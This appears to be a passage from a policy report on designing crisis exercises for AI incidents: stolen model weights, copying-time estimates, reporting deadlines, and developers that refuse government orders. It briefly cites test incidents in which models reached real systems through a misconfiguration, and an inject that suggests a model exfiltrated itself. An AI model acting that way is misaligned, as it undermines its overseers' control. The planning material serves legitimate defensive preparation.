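| Preserve evidence | The company and its cloud provider | The company; courts and investigators can demand records | Instructions on what to keep before repairs begin | Unaltered logs and copies of affected servers |
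| Assess capability | The company; government testers if they have the model | The company, where testing is voluntary | Secret knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers | The model, past test results and engineers' time |
| Notify | The company for customers and investors; government for agencies and allies | Each for its own information, within reporting and secrecy laws | One contact who can receive a confidential report | A first report before all the facts are certain |
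| Attribute | Intelligence agencies and police, with the company's technical evidence | Government for formally blaming a state; the company for its own findings | Enough of the conclusion to block the attacker | Traces of the intrusion, and evidence of whether the model acted alone |
| Warn the public | Both | Government for emergency instructions; the company for its products | Agreement on timing and facts | A plain account of which products are dangerous and why |
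| Compel | Government; the company can enforce its contracts with customers | Courts, regulators and the president, within the law | A specific and lawful order | Advice on whether the order is technically possible |
| Retaliate | Government, through sanctions, prosecution, cyber operations or force | Government | Warning of likely counterattacks | Evidence strong enough to justify action |
| Negotiate abroad | Government; the company can talk to foreign customers and regulators | Government, for commitments by the state | A chance to object to promises it can't keep | An honest account of what it can deliver |

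The gap between ability and authority is most awkward during containment. A developer can cut off a customer in minutes but may not know that the customer is a hospital in the middle of an emergency, while officials who may know which hospitals are at risk can't control access themselves. Under OpenAI's rule, officials would have less than 30 minutes to object to a pause. That is too short to find the right person for the first time, so developers and officials need to agree beforehand which services get a warning call.

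Governments can see patterns that individual companies miss. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), several organisations, including Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, reported possible rogue behaviour by AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all worked with the same Israeli start-up, which may have accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet. Each company could have thought the mistake was its own. An official who received all three reports on the same day could have asked what the companies had in common. An organiser could rehearse this by giving three company players one fact each and seeing whether anybody puts the facts together.

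The government has its own expertise in assessing what a model can do. Biologists with security clearances may recognise that a model's answer would help somebody make a weapon, while the developer's staff may lack the secret information to judge it. The White House has set up a voluntary scheme that can give the federal government up to 30 days of early access to new models. If thieves later take one of these models, officials will already know something about it, but they will know much less about a model that the company was still developing and hadn't submitted.

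A public warning can fail even when the company and the government agree on the facts. In the Societal Warfare games, RAND's players found that hostile messages worked because the people they reached already distrusted the government and AI companies. A joint statement from the two may not persuade those people. State and local officials may also face the problem before federal agencies do, and without understanding the systems involved. An exercise on warnings should therefore include a mayor or a hospital director, who can judge whether the draft warning makes clear what people should do.

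For the last three tasks, a company can practise only its own part. It can rehearse receiving an order, checking that it is genuine and explaining within an hour why the order would or wouldn't work. It can also prepare for counterattacks on its offices and data centres after the government retaliates.

### Why the two sides want different things

A company and a government may each have information the other needs and still be slow to share it. Suppose a developer's engineers suspect on a Friday night that somebody has copied a model. Officials would like to hear immediately, even if it turns out to be a false alarm. The company's lawyers would rather wait until the facts are clear, because customers who sue may use an early admission against it. Reporting immediately could frighten officials for nothing, but waiting until Monday would take a weekend from the government's response if the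 theft is real.

A company that is selling shares has a reason to delay bad news. But it also has to tell investors about events that could affect the value of its business, and it may want to do so while investigators are still asking it to keep quiet to avoid alerting the thief. Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" among the main risks in the prospectus for its share offering, according to Tom's Hardware, but investors can accept a general warning like that much more easily than the news that a particular model has been stolen. An exercise can create this conflict by scheduling a share sale or a results announcement two days after the theft.

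Competition makes delay and secrecy more attractive to developers. If a developer suspends its best model, customers can switch to a competitor the same day. The government, however, would like every developer to stop and check for the same weakness. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting. Only someone with authority over all the companies can ask them to pause together, and no American agency has authority over developers in China.

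CNAS (2026) argues that companies' business strategies may lead customers to demand either more safety and security or less. A developer that sells mainly to banks could lose its largest contracts after a breach caused by carelessness, so its sales director may be the government's best ally in an exercise. A company whose customers mostly want a cheap and permissive model has less to gain from caution.

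Both sides also keep secrets from each other. The company doesn't want officials to pass its research methods to competitors, and officials don't want to reveal the spy or intercepted message they used to identify the thief. The company may then receive a warning too vague to act on, while the government receives a technical report without the useful details, and each may reasonably suspect the other of hiding something. Players can test a compromise, such as clearing two of the company's engineers in advance to see secret intelligence.

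Elections affect governments most directly. In Intelligence Rising, the American team often used its actions to help the president's party win the next vote, and a change of president could break agreements with companies and other countries. Companies also plan around elections. The planners in the Axios story assumed that Democrats would do well in the November 2026 midterms and move quickly to shut AI down after a disaster. A company that expects this may prefer to deal with the current administration, which might itself want to delay bad news until after the vote. Setting the scenario in the last week of October rather than in March will therefore change the discussion.

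### Who should play the company

A company's current employees know the most about how it operates. In CISA's exercises, company employees could describe their own procedures, and an engineer can say at once that a proposed plan won't work. How much they know depends on whom the company sends. A policy director may know what the company has told Congress but not how long it takes to revoke access to a server. Current employees also have the most to lose in front of a regulator, and are likely to avoid promising anything that the company's lawyers haven't approved. Officials will also be more guarded when company employees are present.

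Former staff can speak more freely, though confidentiality agreements may still bind them. Their knowledge goes out of date quickly, since a developer can replace its security systems and half its managers within a year. Their reasons for leaving can also affect how they portray the company. Tom's Hardware mentions a former OpenAI safety employee who blamed today's risks on a lack of safety culture. Somebody with that view may play the chief executive as reckless, while a former colleague who still owns shares may play the same role as responsible. If the organisers invited two former employees from different departments, they would at least hear where the accounts differ.

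The easiest choice is to have the control team play the company, as RAND Europe's organisers did when they invented FlowGPT's developer. The team can make the company as helpful or as difficult as the exercise requires and keep it the same in every session, so the sessions are comparable, but the company will never do anything that surprises the team. In Intelligence Rising, facilitators differed slightly in how they resolved a government's attempt to nationalise a company, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they pushed the story in particular directions. If a control team believes that developers give way under pressure, its imaginary developer will give way when the players apply pressure, and the after-action report will record that pressure works.

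A language model can also play a party that is absent from the exercise. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tried this on 21 July 2026 with members of two committees of the House of Representatives. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes the exercise, in which a bipartisan group played the US government and an AI agent, also called Red Kraken, played the Chinese government. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

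The scenario was a crisis over Taiwan in summer 2027, in which China wanted to slow the movement of American forces. Each side spread a limited number of tokens over ten possible targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI, such as the software that plans deliveries. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

The American team first spread its defences widely, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days. When the Americans protected the main transport hubs, the agent attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers with the military. In the last move, it attacked undefended AI systems for forecasting demand and scheduling cargo, so that the Americans would make decisions based on bad data.

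CSIS concluded that the agent made the game more realistic and showed how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing. The game is weak evidence for the second claim, because an attacker that can respond to the defender's choices will do well by striking where defences are thin, whether or not it acts as a Chinese commander would. CSIS also points out that the attacks resembled real Chinese operations, but some resemblance was likely because the agent had learned from such operations. Its training data would also have missed undetected operations. A better test would have experts on China play the same position and compare their moves with the agent's, preferably over many games.

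A model playing an AI company would have even less relevant training data. Armies publish doctrine and investigators write up cyberattacks, but companies rarely publish what their executives said to each other during a crisis. An agent trained on blog posts and safety policies would probably repeat the company's public positions instead of reasoning as its executives would in private. The organisers would also have to choose whose model to use. A model made by the company being played, or by a competitor, would create a conflict of interest, and a secret scenario shouldn't run on that company's servers.

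A chief executive might spare two hours for an exercise, but a model can play it fifty times, with a cautious lawyer in charge in one run and an impatient investor in the next. CSIS recommends varying such conditions in future games, including how far private companies cooperate. Varying cooperation would be a useful addition to Red Kraken, where House members could protect logistics software by moving a token, without asking anything of the private companies that run much of it.

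Organisers can reduce the bias of any substitute by getting facts from the real company beforehand. A developer that won't send anyone may still answer ten written questions, such as how quickly it can disconnect a data centre, who can approve this at night, and which records it keeps and for how long. The control team can give these answers to whoever plays the company and mark every other answer as a guess. If the players' plan depends on a guess, the organisers can then ask the company about it.

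## Designing an exercise on the theft of model weights

Organisers rehearsing the theft of a frontier model can borrow from at least two published scenarios in which a state steals an American developer's model, or they can invent a theft by criminals. The thief's identity and aims largely determine what players can do afterwards.

### Thefts by states and by criminals

Wasil and colleagues imagine a foreign state that wants a technological lead over the United States. An American developer has built a model that greatly speeds up AI research, but the developer plans to pause for at least a few months because its safeguards aren't ready. The state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build stronger ones. It may lose control of these stronger models because it lacks the safeguards the developer was waiting for. If it keeps control, it can use them to attack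 other countries.

Wasil and colleagues see few options for the US government after the theft, since it would have to reach an agreement with everyone who holds a copy. They would put most of the effort into prevention. For example, the government could order a lockdown of the data centre, put diplomatic pressure on the suspected attacker, or disrupt the attacker's hacking before it succeeds. An exercise for officials should therefore let them act before the weights are stolen.

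The thief is also a state in *AI 2027*, a forecast by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). China's leaders expect only one theft to succeed, because the American developer will tighten its security afterwards, so they consider whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which can triple the pace of the developer's work on algorithms. A monitoring program detects the transfer early one morning, and the company's leaders tell the White House. The president orders cyberattacks on the leading Chinese developer, but these do little immediate damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

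The story moves quickly from alert to retaliation because the signs of a state operation are unmistakable. A designer should hesitate to copy that detail. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation".

The thieves could instead be criminals who rent the stolen model out for hacking. They would need customers, payments and computers, all of which police could target. A state can keep its copy secret in its own data centres, and players might wait years for a sign of it. Theft by criminals therefore makes a livelier exercise, but theft by a state is probably the bigger worry for a national government.

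### How well developers guard their weights

RAND (2024) defined five security levels for model weights, each being the security needed to stop a different class of attacker. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. Level 1 is the ordinary protection found at an average technology company. According to a summary by Kokotajlo and colleagues, level 2 stops low-priority attacks by capable groups, level 3 stops insiders and the best criminal gangs, and levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop attacks by states.

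RAND's security levels cover only how to prevent theft. RAND deliberately left out how to limit the harm after a model is stolen, which is what most of a theft exercise is about.

In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify the report (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Anthropic's account is consistent with it. In August, Anthropic acknowledged in a risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced techniques (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). It added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. OpenAI responded to the Financial Times story by pointing to its multiple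 layers of protection, including AI tools (ProtoThema, *No one is safe*, 2026).

A designer can therefore assume that a capable state could steal the weights, without making the fictional company unusually careless. Foreign intelligence services also have a new motive, because the US National Security Agency warned in the same week that AI companies' undisclosed discoveries posed a significant threat to encryption.

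No frontier developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of its best model's weights. RAND counted one irreversible leak of a top model by 2024, arguably two, citing reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral. The lack of confirmed thefts since then is only mildly reassuring, because the most advanced intruders usually go unnoticed for years.

The closest recent case is at Fireworks AI, which hosts models for more than 10,000 customers. In October 2026, intruders reached customers' datasets and, in some cases, AI models that were only partially created, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks discovered this breach on 6 October. On 24 October, while Fireworks was still dealing with the first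 breach, an intruder reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider. An exercise could copy this case by having the thief come in through a supplier and having a second intrusion interrupt the response to the first.

### Theft, distillation and resold access

People sometimes also use "theft" to describe distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of distilling its Claude models. CyberScoop reports that the largest campaign, by operators affiliated with Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

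Distillation produces a different model that imitates some of the original's abilities, without giving the copier the weights. The copier gets the answers through the developer's ordinary service, so the developer can block the accounts. A thief who copies the weights gets the original with all its abilities and can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring. RAND included distillation among its 38 methods of attack to cover mimicry as well as copying, but players who treat the two as the same problem will choose the wrong remedy.

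Foreign use of a model can also come from resold access. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic found that two of the labs, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had silently forwarded their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. To a customer, that would look much like a stolen copy. The developer can tell the difference by checking whether its own servers produced the answers. If they did, the developer can cut off the service's access within minutes, which it can't do with a stolen copy or a distilled imitation.

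### The copying time

The designer should work out how long the theft takes before writing any injects, because this decides whether players can still stop it. The formula is:

copying time in seconds = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ connection speed in bits per second

A model with one trillion parameters (its individual weights), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. At 8 bits per byte, that is 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days.

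| Connection speed | 1 terabyte | 2.5 terabytes | 10 terabytes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 33 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 5.6 hours | 22 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.3 days | 9.3 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 23 days | 93 days |

Designers can also use this calculation to check other people's scenarios. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, thieves remove 2.5 terabytes in under two hours, which requires an average of at least 2.8 gigabits per second. The scenario describes the file as 5 trillion parameters in half precision, which normally means two bytes per parameter. That would make the file 10 terabytes, and the thieves would need about 11 gigabits per second. The 2.5-terabyte size fits half a byte per parameter, so the "half precision" label seems to be wrong, and the theft remains plausible.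 But a designer who relied on the parameter count and the label would calculate a file size four times too big.

Players can stop the copying only if the time before the alert plus their response time is shorter than the copying time. Suppose an alert comes one hour after a one-terabyte copy begins. At 10 gigabits per second, the thief finished 47 minutes ago. At 1 gigabit per second, the thief has 45% of the file and players have 73 minutes to act. At 10 megabits per second, the thief has less than half a percent, but such a slow transfer is much easier to miss, so a realistic alert might come on the fourth day.

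These speeds produce different exercises. The fast copy suits ministers, who would rarely hear of a theft in time to stop it. The medium copy tests whether a company's night staff have the authority to act. Only the slow copy lets players decide whether to leave the connection open for a day, which an intelligence agency might request so that it can trace the thief. The thief would copy another 11% of the file in that time.

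A company can also use the formula to plan its defence. If it limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold its weights to 10 megabits per second, a theft that would have taken an evening takes more than a week. But the limit also slows down training across several data centres, which have to exchange large files quickly, so the developer in *AI 2027* keeps the links between its data centres open even after the theft.

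### Setting up the example

The example below is about a fictional American company, Tamarack, and its best model, Osprey, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Osprey has one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. Tamarack is publicly traded and sells access to Osprey in the United States and Europe.

The exercise tests whether Tamarack and the US government can recognise a theft, tell the right people and protect likely victims before the stolen model does serious harm. It needs about four hours and two rooms. Tamarack's players include a security engineer, a chief executive, a lawyer and somebody responsible for customers. The government's players include officials from CISA, the FBI, an intelligence agency, the health department and the White House. Players in different rooms can communicate only by telephone or message, through the control team, so that the note-takers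 can time every contact.

At the start, only the control team knows that a foreign intelligence service has recruited an engineer at one of Tamarack's suppliers and is using his account to copy Osprey. Later, one of the service's contractors will secretly sell a copy to criminals, who will rent it out for hacking. This scenario adds a criminal business to the state and insider from Wasil and colleagues, so that the players eventually see the model in use. Players who blame only the state or only the criminals will be partly wrong.

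| Turn | What Tamarack knows | What the government knows | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Friday 5 March 2027, 10.40 p.m. | A large transfer is leaving a server that holds Osprey | A foreign service has shown interest in Osprey | Nothing |
| 2. Sunday 7 March, 2 p.m. | A complete copy has left through a supplier's account | Whatever Tamarack has told it | Nothing |
| 3. Monday 22 March, 9 a.m. | A hacking service gives answers that resemble Osprey's | Attacks on hospitals abroad have increased | Hospitals are under attack |
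| 4. Wednesday 31 March, 3 p.m. | A reporter has the story | The reporter has also called the White House | The story appears at 6 p.m. |

### Turn 1: an ambiguous alert

The copying began at 9.40 p.m. at 1 gigabit per second and will finish at 11.53 p.m. The alert comes at 10.40. Tamarack's players know the size of the transfer so far but not what is in it. The control team then gives them several innocent or misleading explanations:

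- **10.50 p.m.** An engineer remembers that somebody scheduled a backup to another data centre this weekend.
- **10.55 p.m.** The customer team has spent the week blocking fraudulent accounts that harvest Osprey's answers, and assumes that the alert is about them.
- **11.00 p.m.** A testing team reports that an Osprey agent may have had internet access since the afternoon.

Players can rule out distillation by comparing data volumes. If each answer is about 4 kilobytes, even 3 million exchanges a day come to only 12 gigabytes, whereas 450 gigabytes have left one server in an hour. The testing team's report is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests, after a misconfiguration gave them internet access. Tamarack's players should therefore consider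 that the model itself might be responsible for the transfer.

The designer can make the turn harder by removing some logs. This is realistic, since Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, according to ai.rud.is (2026).

The main decision is whether to disconnect the server before anyone knows what is happening. Customers also use the server, so disconnecting it will interrupt their work. To stop players from doing everything at once, the control team sets a time in minutes for each action, using figures from a real company if it can get them. Reaching the engineer on call might take 10 minutes, checking for a scheduled transfer 25, finding the vice-president who can approve a disconnection 15, and disconnecting 5. A team that does all this finishes at 11.35 p.m., when 86% of the file has been transferred. If it also spends 20 minutes consulting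 a lawyer, it finishes at 11.55, two minutes after the transfer is complete.

Some players may find a less disruptive first step. At 10.45 they could slow the connection to 10 megabits per second, so that the rest of the file would take about five days to transfer. This would give them time to make their calls without shutting customers out completely or losing the model. The control team needs an engineer who can judge whether this would work on the company's systems, and what an incomplete copy would be worth to the thief.

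Players in the government room start with an intelligence report that a foreign service has been asking about Osprey and a supplier, so that they have something to do before Tamarack calls. The source is secret, and they have to decide whether to warn Tamarack, whom to call on a Friday night and how much to reveal. A useful warning could reach Tamarack's players while they are still arguing about the backup.

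Note-takers record when somebody first mentions theft, when the players reach a person who can approve a disconnection, and what evidence that person asks for. They also record whether anyone preserves the server's memory and logs before changing anything on it. In the government room, they record who had a phone number for somebody at Tamarack who would answer.

A team that acts quickly will stop the transfer, but the remaining turns only work if a theft has occurred. The control team can use a contingency inject to reveal that the thief took an older version of Osprey from the supplier's test server on Tuesday. The older version should be noticeably worse at hacking, so that players benefit from having acted quickly. If the thief gets the same model whatever the players do, they will reasonably conclude that their speed made no difference.

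### Turn 2: confirmation that a copy has left

On Sunday afternoon, Tamarack's investigators establish that a complete copy of the weights was transferred out through the account of the supplier's engineer, who isn't answering his phone. If the players stopped the transfer on Friday, the investigators find the older copy instead. Nobody has been hurt, and there is no sign of the model.

Players will need to ask early on whether the thief can run the model, which requires the architecture (the design into which the weights fit) as well as the weights. RAND points out that the architecture is much smaller than the weights, and so easier to steal, and that a thief might infer it from the weights. The government shouldn't assume that the thief lacks the code he needs, though Tamarack's engineers may hope so. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* rates protection against the theft of research secrets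 separately from protection of the weights, and players should likewise ask what else the intruder took. The control team then reveals that he downloaded some of Tamarack's research code in January.

If Tamarack has called the government, the next inject comes from CISA's player, who asks what Osprey can do without its safeguards and wants an answer within an hour. Tamarack has test results, but most come from the version with safeguards. It may also have no official rating to offer. Anthropic's policy on dangerous abilities, for example, has no formal threshold for hacking, according to ai.rud.is. Players have to describe the danger in practical terms, such as the kinds of software in which Osprey has found serious flaws.

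Tamarack also has to decide:

- whether to keep selling access to Osprey while the intruder may still be in its systems
- whether to tell rival developers that use the same supplier
- who calls the supplier, since a careless call could alert the thief
- whether to tell investors, customers or regulators, and in what order

The government has to decide whether the theft is already a national crisis. It can also ask cloud companies to look for unknown customers who are suddenly running a very large model. That search could find criminals who rent their computers, but not a state that uses its own data centres, so officials have to judge whether a search that may find nothing justifies telling more companies about the theft.

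Note-takers keep the text of Tamarack's first report to the government. They check whether it separates what the company knows from what it suspects, and whether it names someone who can answer questions overnight. They also record every fact that one room had and the other needed, and how long it took to reach the other room. If Tamarack doesn't call, the control team lets the turn run for 20 minutes before an FBI agent calls the company about the missing engineer.

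### Turn 3: signs of use abroad

Two weeks later, a security firm in Europe reports a new hacking service. Customers pay by the hour, and the service carries out requests that Osprey would refuse on Tamarack's own system. Hospitals in two countries are under attack. One hospital has diverted its ambulances, and a patient has died on the longer journey. Nobody has shown that the attackers used the service.

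Tamarack's engineers must work out what the service is running. They can send it distinctive questions, compare the answers with Osprey's, and check whether Tamarack's own servers handled the requests. The control team tells them that the answers match almost word for word and that Tamarack's servers received none of the requests. This rules out resold access and makes a distilled imitation unlikely. To test overconfident players, the control team adds a foreign company's new model that also sounds like Osprey. It turns out to be an imitation, and officials who have already drafted an accusation of theft should have to withdraw it.

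The exercise should move faster than most officials expect. CyberScoop describes a breach in which intruders went from one stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another breach, AI agents did nearly all the work of taking more than 2,100 access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. If the White House player schedules a meeting for the next morning, the control team can reasonably add another hospital to the list of those affected before the meeting starts.

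The government can do more about this business than about the original theft. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), a RAND report on AI-enabled cyberattacks, groups its questions for policymakers by area: private companies, diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military and intelligence. The facilitator can ask players for one action in each area. For example, the FBI might ask foreign police to seize the service's computers while treasury officials trace its payments. Players will probably disagree about who is behind the service, as RAND's players did in other exercises, and the facilitator should make them say which actions can wait until they know.

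None of this affects the copy that the foreign service still has. The most useful defence may be Osprey itself, since Tamarack has the same model as the thief and knows far better how to use it. Its engineers can use Osprey to search hospital software for the flaws the thief could find, and report them to Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse, for repair. This work takes staff and computers away from paying customers, and the company's players should have to decide how many of each to divert, and for how long.

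Officials want to warn hospitals. A warning that mentions a stolen AI model would reveal the theft, while one that only asks hospitals to install urgent updates may not persuade a busy hospital to interrupt its work. The health department's player should write the actual message, in no more than 100 words. Note-takers record when it is ready, who has to approve it and whether a hospital could act on it that night. They also record how sure the players were of each claim about the thief, and what they did based on it.

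### Turn 4: public disclosure

At 3 p.m. on 31 March, a reporter tells Tamarack and the White House that she will publish at 6 p.m. She knows about the theft and the hospitals, but wrongly believes that the thief also took customers' conversations. The players in the two rooms have to decide what to confirm and whether to correct her mistake, since a correction would confirm the rest of her story.

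At 4 p.m. one of Tamarack's customers publishes its own notice about the breach. Greig reports that Notion, a customer of Fireworks, did the same after real breaches there. Fireworks published its updated account on 9 November, about five weeks after it discovered the first breach. Tamarack has had less than four weeks, but customers will still ask why it didn't tell them earlier.

At 4.30 somebody posts a link that supposedly leads to Osprey's weights. Until now only a foreign service and a criminal group have had the model, but if the link is genuine, anyone may soon have it, as with an open-weight model. The file could also be fake, or infect the computers of people who download it. Players have to decide whether to ask websites to remove the link without knowing which of these is true. As with the disconnection in the first turn, waiting is risky, because people may be downloading the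 file in the meantime.

The players in each room have to produce a statement by 5.30 p.m. The control team compares the two statements and reads out every contradiction. Note-takers mark any claim that the players' records don't support, such as an assurance that Tamarack has contained the incident. They also note whether either statement includes instructions for hospitals and businesses.

### Which reporting deadlines apply

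Some of the rules on when a company must report stolen model weights depend on whether the theft has injured anyone. Players often assume instead that the company must report a theft this serious immediately.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to report it to an appropriate authority, such as the police. But the Act counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. That provision therefore doesn't require a report on the Sunday when Tamarack confirms the theft.

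New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a theft that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, two months before the exercise is set. Tamarack's lawyer would have to check the amended definition before deciding whether a theft that has not yet caused harm counts.

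The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is clearer on this point. Companies can sign it voluntarily as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the copying of its weights, within five days of becoming aware of it, even if no one has been injured.

Because Tamarack is listed, it also has duties to investors. A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The attorney general can allow a delay for national security reasons.

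A proposed 24-hour rule would be much stricter. The table shows how it would fit the exercise if it covered every confirmed theft.

| Rule | Does a theft without injuries count? | Deadline in the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed 24-hour rule | Yes, in this version | Monday 8 March, 2 p.m. |
| New York, 72 hours | Depends on the amended definition | Wednesday 10 March, 2 p.m., if it counts |
| EU code, five days | Yes, for companies that signed | Friday 12 March |
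| US securities rule, four business days | Yes, if it is material | Friday 12 March, if Tamarack decides on Monday 8 March |
| California, 15 days | No | Tuesday 6 April, if Tamarack links the patient's death to the theft on 22 March |
| California, 24 hours | No, unless another reportable incident creates the danger | Tuesday 23 March, if the attacks then pose an imminent risk of death |

Tamarack may therefore have to tell the EU about the theft more than three weeks before it has to tell California. American investigators may meanwhile be asking it to keep the theft quiet. The player acting as Tamarack's lawyer should be left to raise this conflict herself in the second turn. If she doesn't, the control team can have an EU official call on 12 March.

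It is harder to decide whether the company must report the patient's death in the third turn. California's definition requires that the theft result in the death, but nobody knows whether the attackers used Osprey. A cautious company would report anyway, while one that feared a lawsuit might wait for proof. The control team should let the players argue about it, because a real company would have the same argument.

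A lawyer should confirm all these deadlines in the week before the exercise, because they come from the rules as adopted and politicians in Washington have been trying to override state AI laws. The organisers can then run the second turn twice, once under current law and once with the 24-hour rule. The stricter rule is less valuable than it looks if the early report contains nothing officials can use, but a report that lets them start checking hospitals' software two weeks sooner is a good argument for it.

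### Judging the players

The players can't get the model back after the first turn, so the following criteria are more useful tests than recovery. The times are starting points, which each organisation should adjust to its own plan.

- **Containment.** Within 30 minutes of the alert, Tamarack slows or cuts the connection, or somebody with authority decides to leave it open and gives a reason.
- **Diagnosis.** In the first turn, players name at least three possible causes and the evidence that would separate them. In the third, they establish whether they are facing a stolen copy, a distilled imitation or resold access before accusing anyone.
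- **Evidence.** Investigators could still reconstruct the intrusion from what players preserved.
- **Notification.** Tamarack gives the government a first report within 12 hours of confirming the theft, marks what is uncertain, and records why each legal deadline does or doesn't apply.
- **Protection.** Hospitals receive an instruction they can follow within four hours of the first sign of use abroad.
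- **Honesty.** Neither room makes a public statement that its own records contradict.

The evaluators should judge each decision by what players knew when they made it. A team that ignores the alert because it likes the backup theory has made a poor decision, even if the thief's connection happens to fail at 11 p.m. The after-action report should also distinguish delays caused by people from those caused by procedures. If the engineer wanted to disconnect the server at 10.50 but had to find a vice-president first, the company should change who can approve it rather than train the engineer.

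The organisers can check the containment criterion by repeating the first turn with another team and the same injects, but making a harmless backup the true cause. Some teams will disconnect the server, learn that they interrupted service for thousands of customers unnecessarily, and say that they would hesitate next time. Tamarack then needs a less disruptive first step, such as slowing the connection, that its night staff can take without fearing for their jobs if the alarm is false.

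## Designing an exercise on a developer that will not cooperate

In the theft exercise, Tamarack and the government both want to limit the damage, and they argue mostly about timing and secrecy. The disagreement is more fundamental when a developer doesn't do what officials want. The developer may have good reasons and may even be right. In the best-documented real case, from June 2026, Anthropic disputed the US government's evidence but obeyed its order within hours.

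### Seven forms of non-cooperation

Officials can easily mistake one kind of non-cooperation for another, because in each case the deadline passes and nothing happens. But the right response depends on why the company hasn't acted. A fine may get a stalling company to act, but it won't help a company do something its software doesn't allow. Organisers should therefore decide which kind they want to rehearse before they write the scenario.

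| Form | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding information | The company blocks suspicious accounts and tells nobody | Whether officials know what to ask for and can demand it |
| Denying access | Government testers can't use the model without its safeguards | Whether officials can judge the danger another way, or offer conditions the company would accept |
| Disputing the facts | The company says that rival models can do the same thing | Whether somebody both sides trust can check quickly |
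| Delaying on legal advice | The lawyer wants the request in writing | Whether officials can write a clear request and protect the company from lawsuits |
| Refusing to withdraw a model | The chief executive thinks the product is safe and keeps selling it | Whether officials have a lawful order available and are willing to use it |
| Being under another state's jurisdiction | The company's own government tells it not to comply | Diplomacy, and defences at home |
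| Being unable to comply | The company can't tell which users are foreigners | Whether officials ask what is possible before they write an order |

Refusing to withdraw a model is the form of non-cooperation closest to open defiance, but even that may be legal, because a company can decline a request that has no legal force. State funding doesn't prevent non-cooperation either, since FlowGPT's developer could choose which evidence to share with the ministers who had backed it.

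### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defending computer networks.

Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to make a model do things its safeguards should block. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without details. The models were still up when the Commerce Department's formal order arrived at 5.21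 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

The 90 minutes therefore seem to belong to the phone call, although *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, places them after the order. The difference matters because Anthropic didn't do what officials demanded by phone, but it obeyed the order while publicly disputing the reasons for it.

The order required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreign nationals in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers.

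#### Each side's reasons

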